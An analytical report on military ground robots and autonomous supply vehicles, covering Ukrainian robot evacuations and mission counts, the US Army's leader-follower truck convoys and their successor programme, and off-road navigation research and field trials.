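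In autumn 2025, a robot rescued a soldier with a shattered foot after six others had failed to reach him. He had spent 33 days in a settlement under Russian control, living on food and water dropped by aerial drones. The First Separate Medical Battalion lost all six of the earlier robots, four of which belonged to neighbouring units. Mines, drones and small-arms fire destroyed the six robots, according to *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War* (Bidochko, 2026).

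Ukrinform's *AFU use robotic complex to evacuate wounded soldier from enemy-controlled territory* gives the battalion's figures for the seventh attempt, in which the robot covered 64 km in 5 hours 58 minutes. An anti-personnel mine wrecked a wheel on the way in, and the robot drove the remaining 37 km with the damaged wheel. A drone struck it on the way out, but the armoured capsule protected the soldier. *Robot rescue*, in the British Army's magazine *Soldier*, notes that the vehicle stayed controllable after the mine blast; if the blast had cut the link, the attempt would probably have failed and another would have been needed.

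The battalion's average speed of 13 km/h doesn't quite match its other figures, since 64 km in six hours is 10.7 km/h. The average may cover only the time when the robot was moving, which would leave about an hour of stops. The Modern War Institute places the soldier 64 km inside Russian-held territory, but that is the length of the whole route, and *Soldier* puts him about 30 km behind the lines.

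The longer trip took half as long as the shorter one, so distance alone doesn't reliably predict how long an operator will be at the controls. Ukrainian soldiers disagree about how readily to use robots for casualties. The 3rd Assault Brigade reports that it now uses robots for all its battlefield evacuations. A soldier quoted in Militarnyi's *Khartiia ground drone evacuates wounded soldier 12 km from the front line* calls them a last resort for when there is no safer way to pick someone up.

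### Counting the missions

Rescues like these are a small part of the work. Monthly figures in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) add up to 101,992 supply and evacuation missions between 1 January and 20 August 2026. The pace has kept rising, and Farrell's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports 31,398 missions in October, over four times January's 7,511.

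Other numbers in the press look inconsistent with these, but most of the differences have simple explanations:

- CEPA reports "more than 7,000" missions in April, when the official count is 11,028. That looks like the January figure with the wrong month attached, since Litnarovych, in *Ukraine Sends Ground Robots on 7,000 Frontline Missions in a Single Month*, had already given it for January.
- At the end of July the ministry announced 66,300 missions "since the start of the year". The monthly figures reach that total at the end of June, so the announcement evidently left July out.
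- UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Moves to Replace Frontline Soldiers with 25,000 Ground Robots* (2026) gives about 21,500 for the first quarter, against 24,543 in the later series. This was probably an early tally.
- The ministry also revises its counts. July went from 19,969 to 19,940 and then to 19,935, too little to matter.

The definition of a mission is unclear. Farrell explains that units log each successful mission in Delta, the army's battlefield software, and earn points that they can spend on equipment. Staff at Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency, verify the entries. The points give units an incentive to record every successful run, and perhaps to split one long run into two. The log excludes failed trips. A Ukrainian officer quoted by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions robots fail to arrive four times out of five. At that rate, 100 logged missions could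 represent 500 departures.

Some of the growth may also come from more units reporting. Bidochko writes that the number of units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May. Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions* (2026) more carefully describes them as units that report completed missions. Dividing the monthly totals by those numbers gives about 64 missions per unit in January and 61 in May. So more units began using the robots, or more began logging their missions, while the average unit did no more than before.

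Tonnage is harder than a mission count to inflate by splitting trips. The 3rd Assault Brigade says its robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a year later. The ministry's *Machines instead of people* (2026) gives typical loads of 200 to 300 kg, so 300 tons means 1,000 to 1,500 deliveries a month, equivalent to roughly 15,000 loads carried on soldiers' backs. One brigade would then have made between 13 and 20 percent of all the missions in the country that month. That is possible for a brigade with its own robot battalion, but it shows how unevenly Ukraine's robots were distributed.

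In February 2026, Kostiuk and colleagues still called Ukraine's ground robots experimental, and blamed poor communications and the enemy's ability to observe the battlefield. The number of missions has more than tripled since then. The robots are clearly past the experimental stage for moving supplies, although communications are still poor.

### Does it save 30 percent of the losses?

According to Bidochko, the General Staff's estimate of up to 30 percent fewer losses came from a 2024 model. Rivero presents the reduction as already achieved, writing that robots "have reduced personnel casualties by up to 30 percent".

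The dates count against Rivero's version, because Ukraine hardly had enough ground robots in 2024 for anyone to measure their effect. The government paid for its first robots only in November 2024, the same month it opened its first school for operators. By Rivero's own figures, industry delivered 2,000 ground robots in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025.

The 30 percent figure is also an upper limit, and it would be hard to reach. If supply runs and evacuations cause 40 percent of a unit's losses, robots have to prevent three-quarters of those to reduce total losses by 30 percent. In Iraq and Afghanistan, resupply caused about a tenth of US Army casualties, so replacing every driver would have fallen far short of 30 percent. The share in Ukraine is surely higher now that drones target anyone who moves. A 30 percent reduction may be realistic for a unit whose soldiers are mostly hit on the way to or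 from their positions, but it seems unlikely for the army as a whole.

Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, has said that robots could reduce the need for front-line infantry by up to 30 percent by the end of 2026. His forecast is about how many soldiers a position needs, not how many get hurt. CEPA also quotes a ministry statement from April that robots had saved lives "more than 22,000 times". That figure is very close to the number of missions up to then, so the ministry seems to have counted every trip as a life saved, including those that only delivered water.

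Properly measuring how robots affect casualties would require comparing losses on supply and evacuation trips in similar units with and without them, in the same sector and at the same intensity of fighting. Armies at war seldom publish such data. Bidochko suggests tracking the hours of human exposure avoided, which is easier because the mission logs already exist. Someone would still have to judge whether each robot trip replaced one that would have exposed people, since some loads would otherwise have gone by air or not at all.

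## Truck convoys that follow a crewed leader

In a leader-follower convoy, the driver of the first truck chooses the way around a crater or a wreck and the trucks behind follow the same path, so they need much less judgement than a vehicle travelling alone. The US Army equipped a truck company with such a system, closed the programme in 2023, and is now preparing to buy a similar system from another supplier.

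### How a truck follows

An Army project officer quoted in Military Times' *Robot truck convoys?* (2021) compared the system to Pac-Man, with the follower trucks gobbling up electronic breadcrumbs that the lead truck drops.

1. The lead truck records its position, direction and speed many times a second.
2. It sends this record to the trucks behind it by radio.
3. Each follower works out where it is. Satellite positioning gives its place on the map, while radar and lidar (laser range-finding) measure the distance to the truck ahead and pick up anything in between.
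4. The follower's computer compares its position with the recorded path, steers toward the path, and speeds up or slows down to keep a set gap.

The computer needs electronic control of the accelerator, brakes and steering, which engineers call drive-by-wire. The Army's kit did not work with hydraulic brakes or throttles, but engineers had used it on 21 kinds of vehicle by 2021.

Civilian lane-keeping systems depend on painted lines. Johnson and colleagues explained that the Army's trucks used the same commercial sensors but had extra software for following a leader across open ground. They wrote that the trucks could already follow on any surface as if each had a full crew. One author commanded the company testing the trucks and another worked on the requirement, so they knew the system well but had a stake in it.

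The followers copied the leader and did not stop at stop signs or make left turns by themselves, which is one reason the Army kept them off civilian roads. A follower may reach a junction many seconds after the leader, when the traffic has changed.

Following also becomes harder when jamming blocks the radio and satellite positioning, and radio transmissions can give away the convoy's location. *Constant Time-Delay Leader Following with Neural Networks and Invariant Extended Kalman Filters* (Antonyshyn, Marques de Araujo and Givigi, 2026) tested a method that needs neither radio nor satellite positioning. The follower repeatedly measures the leader's position relative to its own and keeps track of its own movement. It uses both to work out where the leader was a fixed time ago, then tries to drive through the same spot. The estimate becomes less certain the further ahead it reaches, because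 errors in the follower's own motion build up.

The tests used one follower, in simulation and on real robots. They did not cover how a vehicle would detect its leader through dust or rain, which a supply truck would need to do to use the method.

### Spacing and the growth of errors

A simple rule for the distance between trucks is:

**gap = standstill distance + speed × time delay**

The standstill distance keeps the trucks apart when the convoy stops. Without it, a follower that copied the leader's movements exactly, two seconds late, would drive into the back of the leader. The second part of the rule makes the gap grow with speed, so the follower always has the same time to react.

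At 40 km/h a truck covers 11.1 metres a second. With illustrative settings of a 10 m standstill distance and a 2-second delay, the gap between trucks is 10 + 11.1 × 2, or about 32 m. At 20 km/h it is about 21 m. A commander who fears that one bomb could hit two trucks may want more space, and a 5-second delay at 40 km/h gives about 66 m. With trucks 11 m long, a convoy of a leader and nine followers would then be about 700 m long instead of 400 m, which makes it easier for other traffic to cut in and harder for escorts to protect the whole line.

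Small spacing errors can grow as they pass down the convoy. Suppose the leader brakes and the first follower gets 2 m too close before it recovers. The second follower reacts late to a truck that was itself late, so it may have to brake harder. If each truck's error is 10 percent larger than that of the truck ahead, the fourth follower gets 2.7 m too close and the ninth 4.3 m. If each error is 10 percent smaller, the ninth follower gets less than 0.9 m too close. Engineers call a convoy "string stable" when disturbances shrink as they pass from truck to truck. A longer time gap between trucks usually helps, because each truck can brake more gently. Sending the leader's speed to all followers simultaneously also helps.

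Steering errors can add up in a similar way if each truck follows the one ahead. If every follower cuts a bend 20 cm inside the previous truck's track, the ninth follower will be 1.8 m inside the leader's track, which could put its wheels on a mine that the leader missed. If the 20 cm errors are random, they partly cancel out, and the ninth follower would typically be about 60 cm off.

Followers can avoid this build-up of errors by steering along the leader's recorded path. Every truck then needs an accurate position on the same map, which usually requires satellite positioning. If jamming blocks the satellite signal and the trucks have to follow one another by sight, the errors can start adding up again. Running nine followers is therefore technically harder than running four, even with the same equipment in every truck.

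### The trial at Fort Polk

In 2017 the backers of leader-follower trucks presented the Army with a seven-year plan. The Army Chief of Staff rejected it and told them to give soldiers something "good enough, fast enough, cheap enough" within 36 months, according to *Application of Expedient Leader-Follower Technology to an Infantry Brigade Combat Team* (Bobzin, Leichty and Winkler, 2019). The result was Expedient Leader Follower, which the Army formally approved that May.

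Heavy Duty Trucking's *Lockheed Martin Tests Autonomous System for Military Convoys* (2017) reported more than 55,000 test miles with an earlier kit, which could warn and assist a driver as well as follow a leader. For the new programme, the Army gave the Maryland company Robotic Research a three-year, $49.7 million contract in 2018. The truck maker Oshkosh supplied the drive-by-wire equipment.

The kits were fitted to the Palletized Load System, a five-axle truck that carries eight pallets and can tow a trailer with eight more. Bobzin and colleagues expected two companies to receive the kits in December 2019 for a yearlong evaluation. The demonstration began in September 2020 with one of the two companies, the 41st Transportation Company at Fort Polk, Louisiana. All 60 of its trucks had the kit.

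The Fort Polk unit's company commander said that one crewed truck led four followers. The Army hoped to reach nine followers in the 2030s. Military Times, however, described nine as typical, and a Robotic Research executive told Tadjdeh that convoys usually had seven or eight vehicles. The commander's figure is the most reliable for her unit because she was describing how her own soldiers trained.

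With two soldiers in each crewed truck, the number of people in the cabs would be:

| Trucks | All crewed | One leader for four followers | One leader for nine followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (one squad) | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| 60 (the company) | 120 | 24 | 12 |

The one-to-four system could therefore take 96 of the company's 120 soldiers out of the cabs. Increasing the number of followers to nine would remove only 12 more, so the easier one-to-four system provides most of the protection. The table leaves out gun trucks and other escorts, and assumes that the trucks can keep moving if an attack kills or wounds the lead crew. According to Robotic Research, any truck with the kit could become the leader, but someone would still have to drive it.

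In the trial, soldiers rode in the cabs while the software drove at least 2,000 miles, and a person could take over to get around an obstacle or out of an ambush. The company ran a training mission of three to five days each month and gave the engineers feedback. When soldiers asked for grid lines on the remote-driving cameras to help them judge their surroundings, the engineers added them within 90 days. Later software could form the trucks into a column or park them in a line on command. It could also reverse a truck and trailer without a soldier climbing down to insert a locking pin.

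The Army planned to expand quickly. Johnson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it would have six companies with these trucks in fiscal 2023, fully equipped for one-to-four convoys, or 360 trucks at 60 per company. An official was similarly optimistic in Defense Daily's *Army Leader-Follower Program Heading For Large Exercise; Nearing Production Readiness*.

Robotic Research told Tadjdeh that it was working on leader-follower technology with the US Army, the German defence ministry and the manufacturer Rheinmetall. The company said the US Army wanted its system to work with allied vehicles, so that trucks from different countries could share a convoy.

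### Keeping one soldier in each cab

Months before the Fort Polk demonstration began, *Automating Army Convoys*, a RAND study led by McKay (2020), advised the Army to keep soldiers in the follower trucks for now. The table repeats the study's estimates of soldiers at risk and adds its assessment of how ready each design was.

| RAND's name | Who is on board | Soldiers at risk, compared with current practice | Readiness in 2020, according to RAND |
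|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally manned | A crewed lead truck and one soldier in each follower | 28 percent fewer | Ready for highways and towns |
| Partially unmanned | A crewed lead truck and empty followers | 37 percent fewer | Several years away for highways |
| Fully autonomous | No one in the trucks | 78 percent fewer | The technology did not exist |

The interim design gives up surprisingly little protection compared with empty followers. If halving each follower's crew achieves a 28 percent reduction, removing the whole crew should achieve 56 percent. RAND's figure for empty followers is lower, which implies that this convoy needs more soldiers elsewhere, perhaps in additional lead trucks or escorts.

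The soldier in each cab is there mainly to keep the convoy moving. Developers had mostly tested self-driving systems on well-kept roads with standard signs and markings. McKay pointed out that an Army convoy might meet bad roads, open terrain and herds of animals while under attack. If one truck stops at something its software can't handle, the trucks behind it may have to stop too, making the whole line an easier target. A soldier in the cab can drive around the obstacle, but if the cab is empty, someone may have to get out of another vehicle and walk to the stopped truck.

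This compromise still puts someone in each follower who can be killed and who needs rest, so the trucks can't run around the clock as the Army hopes. A soldier with little to do for hours may also be slow to react when the software fails. McKay's team recognised part of this problem and called the design of the driver's role the main technical drawback. The driver needs to know what the sensors have detected and to receive warnings through more than one sense. Riding alone in a combat zone would also be a major cultural change for soldiers used to having a second person in the cab.

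The remaining soldiers may have harder jobs as well. McKay expected crews in the lead trucks to take on more sensing and decision-making if they had to manage empty trucks behind them. The Army would need more senior drivers and fewer beginners.

RAND's advice to keep drivers in the trucks as an interim step was sound for a system with a short test record, because the trucks could have made real supply runs while engineers collected data on failures. McKay also saw this step as a way to get steady feedback from soldiers before removing the drivers. The Fort Polk company did something similar in training, but the Army never extended the practice to the rest of its trucks.

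### Why the Army closed the programme

In May 2023 an Army spokeswoman told Breaking Defense that the service was closing Expedient Leader Follower and turning the fleet back into ordinary trucks for soldiers to use. The official explanation was that the Army would stop developing its own system and look for commercial products that companies could adapt to military trucks.

Some market evidence supports this explanation. Robotic Research raised $228 million from investors in late 2021 to expand its commercial business, while it told Breaking Defense that it had received $53.1 million from the Army for the programme's last 60 months. When the Army looked for commercial kits, 51 contenders came forward, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Autonomous Navigation Kits*.

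The cost per truck is harder to establish. Bobzin and colleagues cited an estimate that a kit cost about a quarter as much as a new Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, the Army's armoured successor to many of its Humvees. Dividing Robotic Research's $53.1 million by the 80 trucks that had kits in 2021 gives about $660,000 each, excluding Oshkosh's share. Much of that money presumably paid for software development, so the figure is a poor guide to what another kit would have cost.

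Reliability may have contributed to the decision, though the evidence is thin. In early 2022 the Army still planned to make the system more reliable and rugged. A Robotic Research executive told Tadjdeh that the basic software was nearly ready for deployment, but agreed that the sensors needed to be hardened and to work better with the vehicles. Neither account includes how often soldiers had to take over, which would be the most useful measure.

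The trucks drove too few miles at Fort Polk to settle the question. Even if they had driven 2,000 miles without a serious failure, the usual statistical rule would support only the claim, with 95 percent confidence, that such failures happen less than once every 670 miles or so. Four followers together cover about that distance on a 170-mile trip. This calculation assumes that the Army counted each truck's miles separately; if it counted convoy miles, the evidence is about four times stronger. A 2021 test in Arizona added more than 3,000 miles, but these were split among several types of vehicle and two versions of the software.

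*Adapting U.S. Army Acquisition to Ensure the Reliability and Safety* (2023), by analysts at an Army research centre, describes the wider problem. Autonomous vehicles combine decisions by people, machines and software in complicated ways, and limited testing makes that complexity harder for the Army to deal with.

The Army's later choices suggest it did not regard the Fort Polk system as a complete failure. In December 2023 it picked Robotic Research again, as one of three companies competing to supply the replacement. The Army did abandon the in-house software that engineers had merged into the convoy system, as its chief technology officer confirmed in Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts*. The official shift to commercial suppliers is therefore the best-supported reason for the closure.

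### The Autonomous Transport Vehicle System

The replacement, the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S), uses the same type of heavy truck, but the Army requires the kit to allow remote driving and waypoint driving as well as following a leader. Higgins (2023), in *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System*, lists removing soldiers from the vehicles among the programme's aims, an aim that goes further than RAND's interim design.

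Robotic Research, Neya Systems and Carnegie Robotics shared $14.8 million to build four prototypes each, or about $1.2 million per prototype including development work. The plan was to keep up to two of the companies for formal Army tests, have each supply two more prototypes, and then choose one to build another 35. The winner would have supplied 41 trucks in all, fewer than the 60 at Fort Polk.

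In autumn 2024, the Army narrowed the competitors to Carnegie Robotics and Forterra (formerly Robotic Research). The choice did not become public until the following February, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping*. Officials planned to use the trucks in an exercise in California and then give prototypes to soldiers of the 3rd Infantry Division in Georgia.

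Major General Michelle Donahue, who led the Army's logistics training and doctrine centre, expected truck companies to move 50 percent more supplies over time with the new system. The Army needs the increase, since an infantry brigade can move only 58 percent of its own people and equipment in one trip, according to Bobzin and colleagues. A kit adds no cargo space, so most of the gain has to come from more trips. To deliver 50 percent more by running longer, a truck that now runs 12 hours a day would have to run 18, and the Army would still need fresh lead crews, loading teams and time for repairs. The Army can't test Donahue's forecast until a unit uses the trucks for regular deliveries.

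In 2026 the Army chose Carnegie Robotics, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*. Reports of when soldiers will receive the trucks differ:

- **February 2025:** Donahue expected fielding in 12 to 18 months, between February and August 2026. Roaten, in *Budget delays to impact US Army Autonomous Transport Vehicle system fielding*, reported Donahue's warning that it could take 24 months, until February 2027, if the government kept running on temporary budgets.
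- **Also in early 2025:** officials quoted in Defense Daily's *Army Aims To Begin Fielding First Autonomous Logistics Trucks In FY ‘27* aimed to start in fiscal 2027, which runs from October 2026 to September 2027.
- **2026:** after choosing Carnegie Robotics, the Army aimed to give prototypes to a unit by mid-fiscal 2027, or around the end of March 2027.

The March 2027 target is the most recent and most specific. It is close to Donahue's pessimistic estimate and about four years later than the fiscal 2023 rollout planned for the earlier system. It applies to prototypes, so most truck companies will have to wait longer.

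The Army has started preparing for production. SamSearch's *Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)* (2026) reproduces a notice from June in which the Army asks only Carnegie Robotics to submit a proposal for a ten-year contract that leaves the final number of trucks open. The notice includes all three driving modes, so a truck that follows a crewed leader on one trip could drive a planned route without a leader on the next.

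## Vehicles that find their own way across country

A follower truck repeats a path that a driver has just tested. A vehicle driving between waypoints in open country has no such path to follow, so its software must determine which ground can support it, often from a partial view of the terrain.

### From sensors to steering

Most off-road systems combine lidar, cameras and a motion sensor. Lidar measures the shape of the ground, and cameras add colour and texture, which help the computer distinguish grass from rock. The motion sensor tracks how far the vehicle has moved and turned, so the computer can line up each scan with the ones before it.

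The computer merges these scans into a map that moves with the vehicle. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) describes a map covering 100 by 100 metres in squares 40 cm wide, or 62,500 squares. The vehicle sits in the middle, so the map reaches only about 50 m ahead. At 35 mph, ULTRA's top speed, a vehicle would cross that distance in just over three seconds. For each square, the software estimates how difficult it is to cross and the maximum safe speed. A laptop on board repeats the calculation about five times a second, so this kind of driving doesn't need a communications link.

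Engineers can set the costs by rule, for example by giving steep or rough squares a high cost. Triest and colleagues instead used about four hours of recorded human driving. Their software adjusts the costs until its lowest-cost paths resemble the ones the drivers took. It also learns to fill in ground that the sensors can't see, such as the far side of a bush, from recordings in which the vehicle later drove past and scanned it.

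To choose a path, the computer simulates many slightly different combinations of steering and speed. It throws out those that exceed a square's speed limit and scores the rest:

**score = terrain cost along the path + weight × distance still to go**

The lowest score wins. The weight determines how much bad ground the vehicle will cross to get closer to its destination.

The computer then has to make the vehicle follow the path without sliding or rolling over. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) tested this step by itself on a full-size Polaris MRZR, a light military buggy. One program steered while another held the speed. The researchers gave the computer a three-dimensional model of the ground and obstacles in advance, and the only sensor was a combined satellite-positioning and motion unit accurate to about 4 cm. This is a sensible way to test steering, but a supply vehicle under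 jamming would have less precise positioning and a less reliable map.

The cycle repeats as the vehicle moves, and a new obstacle changes the costs and therefore the path. If no acceptable path is left, the vehicle has to back up, stop or call for a person.

### Why the shortest route may lose

In this invented example, each number is the cost of entering a square. The vehicle can move up, down or sideways, but not diagonally.

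| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: dirt track** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **B: mud** | Start (1) | 4 | 9 | 4 | Goal (1) |
| **C: long grass** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The straight route through the mud takes four moves and costs 4 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 18. The track takes six moves and costs 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 8. The grass also takes six moves and costs 11. The planner therefore picks the track, which has the lowest cost even though it is longer than the straight route.

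Suppose the vehicle reaches A2, with a score of 3 so far, and finds a fallen tree across A3. The lowest-scoring route from there cuts across the edge of the mud at B2 and continues through the grass, which adds 13. The whole trip scores 16, whereas a vehicle that knew about the tree from the start could have taken the grass for a score of 11. If the software had marked the grass as impassable, the only remaining route would have been through the deepest mud.

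### Mud, grass, ruts, water and trees

Tall, dense grass has much the same shape as a bank of earth in lidar data, so software that relies on shape alone mistakes it for an obstacle. Jiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, tested such software on a four-wheeled robot. The robot drove 12 percent of a grassy stretch by itself, and people drove the rest. In a car park, it drove 100 percent of the way by itself with the same software.

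To solve this, they had the robot send lidar images of the blocked area to GPT-5, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, whenever it found no path. GPT-5 estimated how much the ground would shake the robot, drain its battery and make its wheels slip. The robot then drove all of the grassy stretch by itself, and in woods the share it drove by itself rose from 23 to 93 percent. But it reached GPT-5 over the internet, so jamming would cut off the help when the vehicle was stuck. An army would need a model that runs on board.

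Mud is a harder problem because the danger lies partly beneath the surface. Jiao and colleagues compared GPT-5's estimates with the robot's measurements as it crossed the ground. The estimates accounted for 74 percent of the variation in power use but only 57 percent of the variation in wheel slip. During a long run reported in *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025), people had to step in eight times. In five of those cases, the tyres were slipping on wet ground even though the software was driving cautiously. The first remedy the researchers suggested was better tyres.

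A rut 30 cm wide may not show up on the vehicle's map if the map is divided into 40 cm squares, especially if grass hangs over the rut. A vehicle that drops into deep ruts may be unable to steer out, or may come to rest on its belly with its wheels spinning freely. Water is also hard to map, because lidar often gets no return from a pool or measures only its surface. The software may then mistake a flooded crater for flat ground, or mistake a harmless puddle for a hole and go around it.

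Dense woods are difficult because tree cover weakens satellite signals, trunks hide what is behind them, and the gaps may be barely wider than the vehicle. The other three interventions on the long run happened among trees. In two of them, the pillars of the robot's sensor mount hid small trees from the lidar, and the trees were also outside the camera's view. In the third, the planner smoothed out two tight turns the robot needed to get between the trunks.

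A 50 m map also leads vehicles into dead ends. If a gap in the trees points toward the destination but closes 80 m further on, the vehicle enters it because the distance part of the score favours that direction. Robots got trapped this way in American government tests in the early 2000s. *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues, 2026) describes software trained on satellite pictures to recognise, from an ordinary camera image, which directions are likely to stay open beyond the map. An all-terrain vehicle with this software needed less human help on courses where it couldn't head straight for the goal. The vehicle doesn't need the satellite pictures during the trip, which is useful when the ground has changed since they were taken.

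### How often a person has to step in

Researchers usually measure these systems by counting interventions, the occasions when a person has to take over. Jiao and colleagues' robot drove the same 1,277 m route five times. Triest and colleagues sent a full-size all-terrain vehicle around a snowy course of about 1.4 km with several versions of their software, apparently once with each. The table's last column extends each intervention rate to a 9 km trip.

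| Test | Software | Interventions per lap | At the same rate over 9 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues, mixed ground | Shape of the ground only | 11 | about 78 |
| Jiao and colleagues, mixed ground | With help from GPT-5 | 3 | about 21 |
| Triest and colleagues, snow | Without filling in unseen ground | 4 | about 26 |
| Triest and colleagues, snow | With filling in and extra caution | 1 | about 6 |

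The abstract of *PIVOT* gives the 11 and 3 interventions alongside a total distance of 6.4 km, which makes the robot look about five times better than it was. The paper also reports that the robot drove itself 69 m between interventions without GPT-5 and 413 m with it, and these distances match the counts only if the counts are for a single lap. Triest and colleagues' abstract reports 80 percent fewer navigation errors, but a drop from four interventions to one is 75 percent, so the abstract seems to count a collision twice.

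The "extra caution" in the last row applies to ground where the software's estimates are uncertain. Suppose a square has an 80 percent chance of carrying a penalty of 2 and a 20 percent chance of carrying a penalty of 12. The average penalty is 4, but a cautious planner can use the average of the worst fifth of outcomes, which is 12. The course included traffic cones, which were not in the training recordings. The software planned a path through them when it used average penalties, while the cautious version went around. The cautious version also drove about 6 percent slower than the version without the extra caution. Each version made only one run, so the difference between one intervention and two could easily be luck, but the cones are a convincing example of how the method helps.

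Extra help can add much more time than that. Jiao and colleagues' robot took 65 minutes to finish a lap with GPT-5, compared with 45 minutes without it, even though people had to rescue it less often. The 65-minute lap averaged about 1.2 km/h, slower than the Bizon evacuation near Pokrovsk. The robot spent most of the extra time on the grass and in the woods, where it had to wait for GPT-5's answers and plan again.

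These rates are only a rough guide to how often a military vehicle would need help. The courses were deliberately difficult, and a vehicle on a supply route along a good track would need far less help. The studies also defined interventions differently. Triest and colleagues' safety operator stepped in when a collision looked imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress. Sivaprakasam and colleagues' operator also stepped in when the vehicle started down a route it could leave only by doubling back, before it got stuck.

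An average can also hide clusters of interventions. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), safety operators tended to step in often and briefly, but only in some parts of a mission. A supply vehicle might likewise cover several kilometres of track unaided and then need help four times in one patch of wood. If jamming also cuts the link there, nobody can help, and a problem that a research team would fix in a minute could leave the vehicle stranded.

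### Four vehicles with the 82nd Airborne

The best-known American trial of cross-country supply took place in 2026 at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, where brigades practise against soldiers playing the enemy. The 3rd Brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division took four ULTRA vehicles on a month-long exercise. Marc Dibernardo, the senior enlisted soldier of the brigade's support battalion, and Dave Rowland, a retired colonel, described the results for the Modern War Institute:

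- The vehicles made more than fifty autonomous runs, several of them longer than 9 km.
- Distribution time on the drop zone, where paratroopers and their supplies land, fell by 52 percent.
- The time needed to recover bundles of supplies fell from 24 hours to 8 in one case.
- One vehicle drove 8 km to a sniper team that had gone 36 hours without food, while another served as a decoy.

The manufacturer's release, carried by ASDNews, adds that the vehicles worked by day and night. Three drove 12 km to help move the brigade's command post, and one scouted a route and found obstacles that the engineers then planned to breach. According to the release, the soldiers invented the decoy tactic in the field.

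The trial is good evidence that soldiers can use these vehicles for real errands over useful distances. Nine kilometres is much longer than any of the research courses above, and the sniper run was a job a commander might well hesitate to give a crew. Soldiers planned it themselves, which suggests that use of the vehicles had moved beyond demonstrations run by the company's engineers.

The figures for time saved are weaker. Dibernardo took part in the trial, and Overland AI sells the vehicle, so neither account is independent. The article's 52 percent is safer than the company's "approximately 50%" because it applies only to the drop zone, while the company's figure covers resupply in general. If distribution there takes two hours of a ten-hour supply operation, cutting it by 52 percent shortens the whole operation by about a tenth.

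Neither account describes a control group, and four extra vehicles of any kind would probably have sped up work on a drop zone. ULTRA is a modified Polaris off-road buggy, so the obvious comparison is with four ordinary buggies and drivers making the same deliveries over the same ground. That comparison might show no gain in speed. The self-driving version could still be worth having because it would free the drivers and keep them out of danger, but those benefits should be measured separately.

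The accounts also don't report how many runs failed or needed intervention. A run in which a soldier had to free the vehicle twice might still count as one of the fifty. Even if all fifty had gone perfectly, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6 percent, by the statistical rule applied earlier to the convoy trucks. Fifty runs in a month is also a light workload for four vehicles, about 12 each. The Ukrainian robot in the Lowy Institute's account made 18 trips in a month, under real attack. Soldiers playing the enemy can test whether a vehicle gets spotted, but not whether it would survive a drone strike.

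Dibernardo and Rowland list open questions about payload, how to transport the vehicles, and how many existing vehicles each one could replace. They also say that performance in heavily wooded, muddy or deeply rutted terrain remains uncertain. An Overland AI manager, by contrast, told Breaking Defense that ULTRA was built for off-roading in the "harshest conditions". The research results favour the more cautious view, since other systems most often needed help in woods and on wet ground.

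By James's figures, an airborne infantry company needs about 1,800 pounds of food and water a day. ULTRA can carry up to 1,000 pounds, so it would need two trips to deliver that, not counting ammunition. It could carry a platoon's daily food and water in one trip.

Scale is harder to judge from a trial with four vehicles, in which the decoy run alone used half the fleet. Dibernardo and Rowland argue that a brigade with twenty would learn much more, and that the remaining doubts are reasons to start using the vehicles now. Their argument makes sense for routine deliveries on ground where soldiers can easily recover a stuck vehicle. It is much less persuasive for carrying the wounded, because a casualty may not survive the wait if the vehicle gets stuck.

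### The Infantry Last Tactical Mile project

The Army's next test will compare several designs. John lists the six companies it chose in August 2026 for the Infantry Last Tactical Mile project: Maren-Go, Overland AI, Forterra, Hendrick's Motorsports, American Rheinmetall and HDT. Each is to deliver four prototypes, 24 in all, according to Breaking Defense's *Army awards 6 companies prototype contracts for last tactical mile program*. After demonstrations, a unit will assess the vehicles in early 2027, and its assessment will inform the decision on what to produce.

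Overland AI will enter ULTRA. American Rheinmetall will enter the Mission Master SP-H with its own self-driving kit, and already supplies this carrier to the US Marines. Forterra has not named its vehicle, but in April it unveiled MESA, a supply and casualty carrier developed with Polaris, so MESA is the likely candidate.

Besides supplying a platoon, the vehicle has to move casualties to a collection point "without causing additional harm to the patient", according to the Army's notice, quoted by Soldier Systems Daily. This affects the software's choice of route, because ground that is fine for ammunition may be dangerous for someone with a broken spine. The planner could increase the penalty for bumpy squares whenever a casualty is on board. In the grid above, doubling the penalty for the track would raise that route's total from 8 to 15, making the grass route, at 11, the better way back.

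The Army has also been testing self-driving software separately from any particular vehicle. The U.S. Army's *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* describes contracts for commercial software, with an evaluation in May 2026 meant partly to judge its reliability. The most useful results from the 2027 assessment would be the number of runs attempted, the number finished without help, and the terrain where the others failed. By running six designs on the same routes, the Army could see whether a failure comes from the terrain or from one company's software, which the Fort Polk trial could not show because it had only one design.

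### Hauling supplies in the Arctic

In very cold regions, soldiers still do much of the hauling by hand. The U.S. Army's *Arctic Mobility Sustainment System tested at US Army Arctic Regions Test Center* describes squads of nine soldiers, or teams of four or five, pulling sleds in Alaska over hilly tundra, through thick forest and across frozen bog. The sleds carry a tent, a heater and the soldiers' basic kit. A robot that could pull the same load would spare a whole squad the work.

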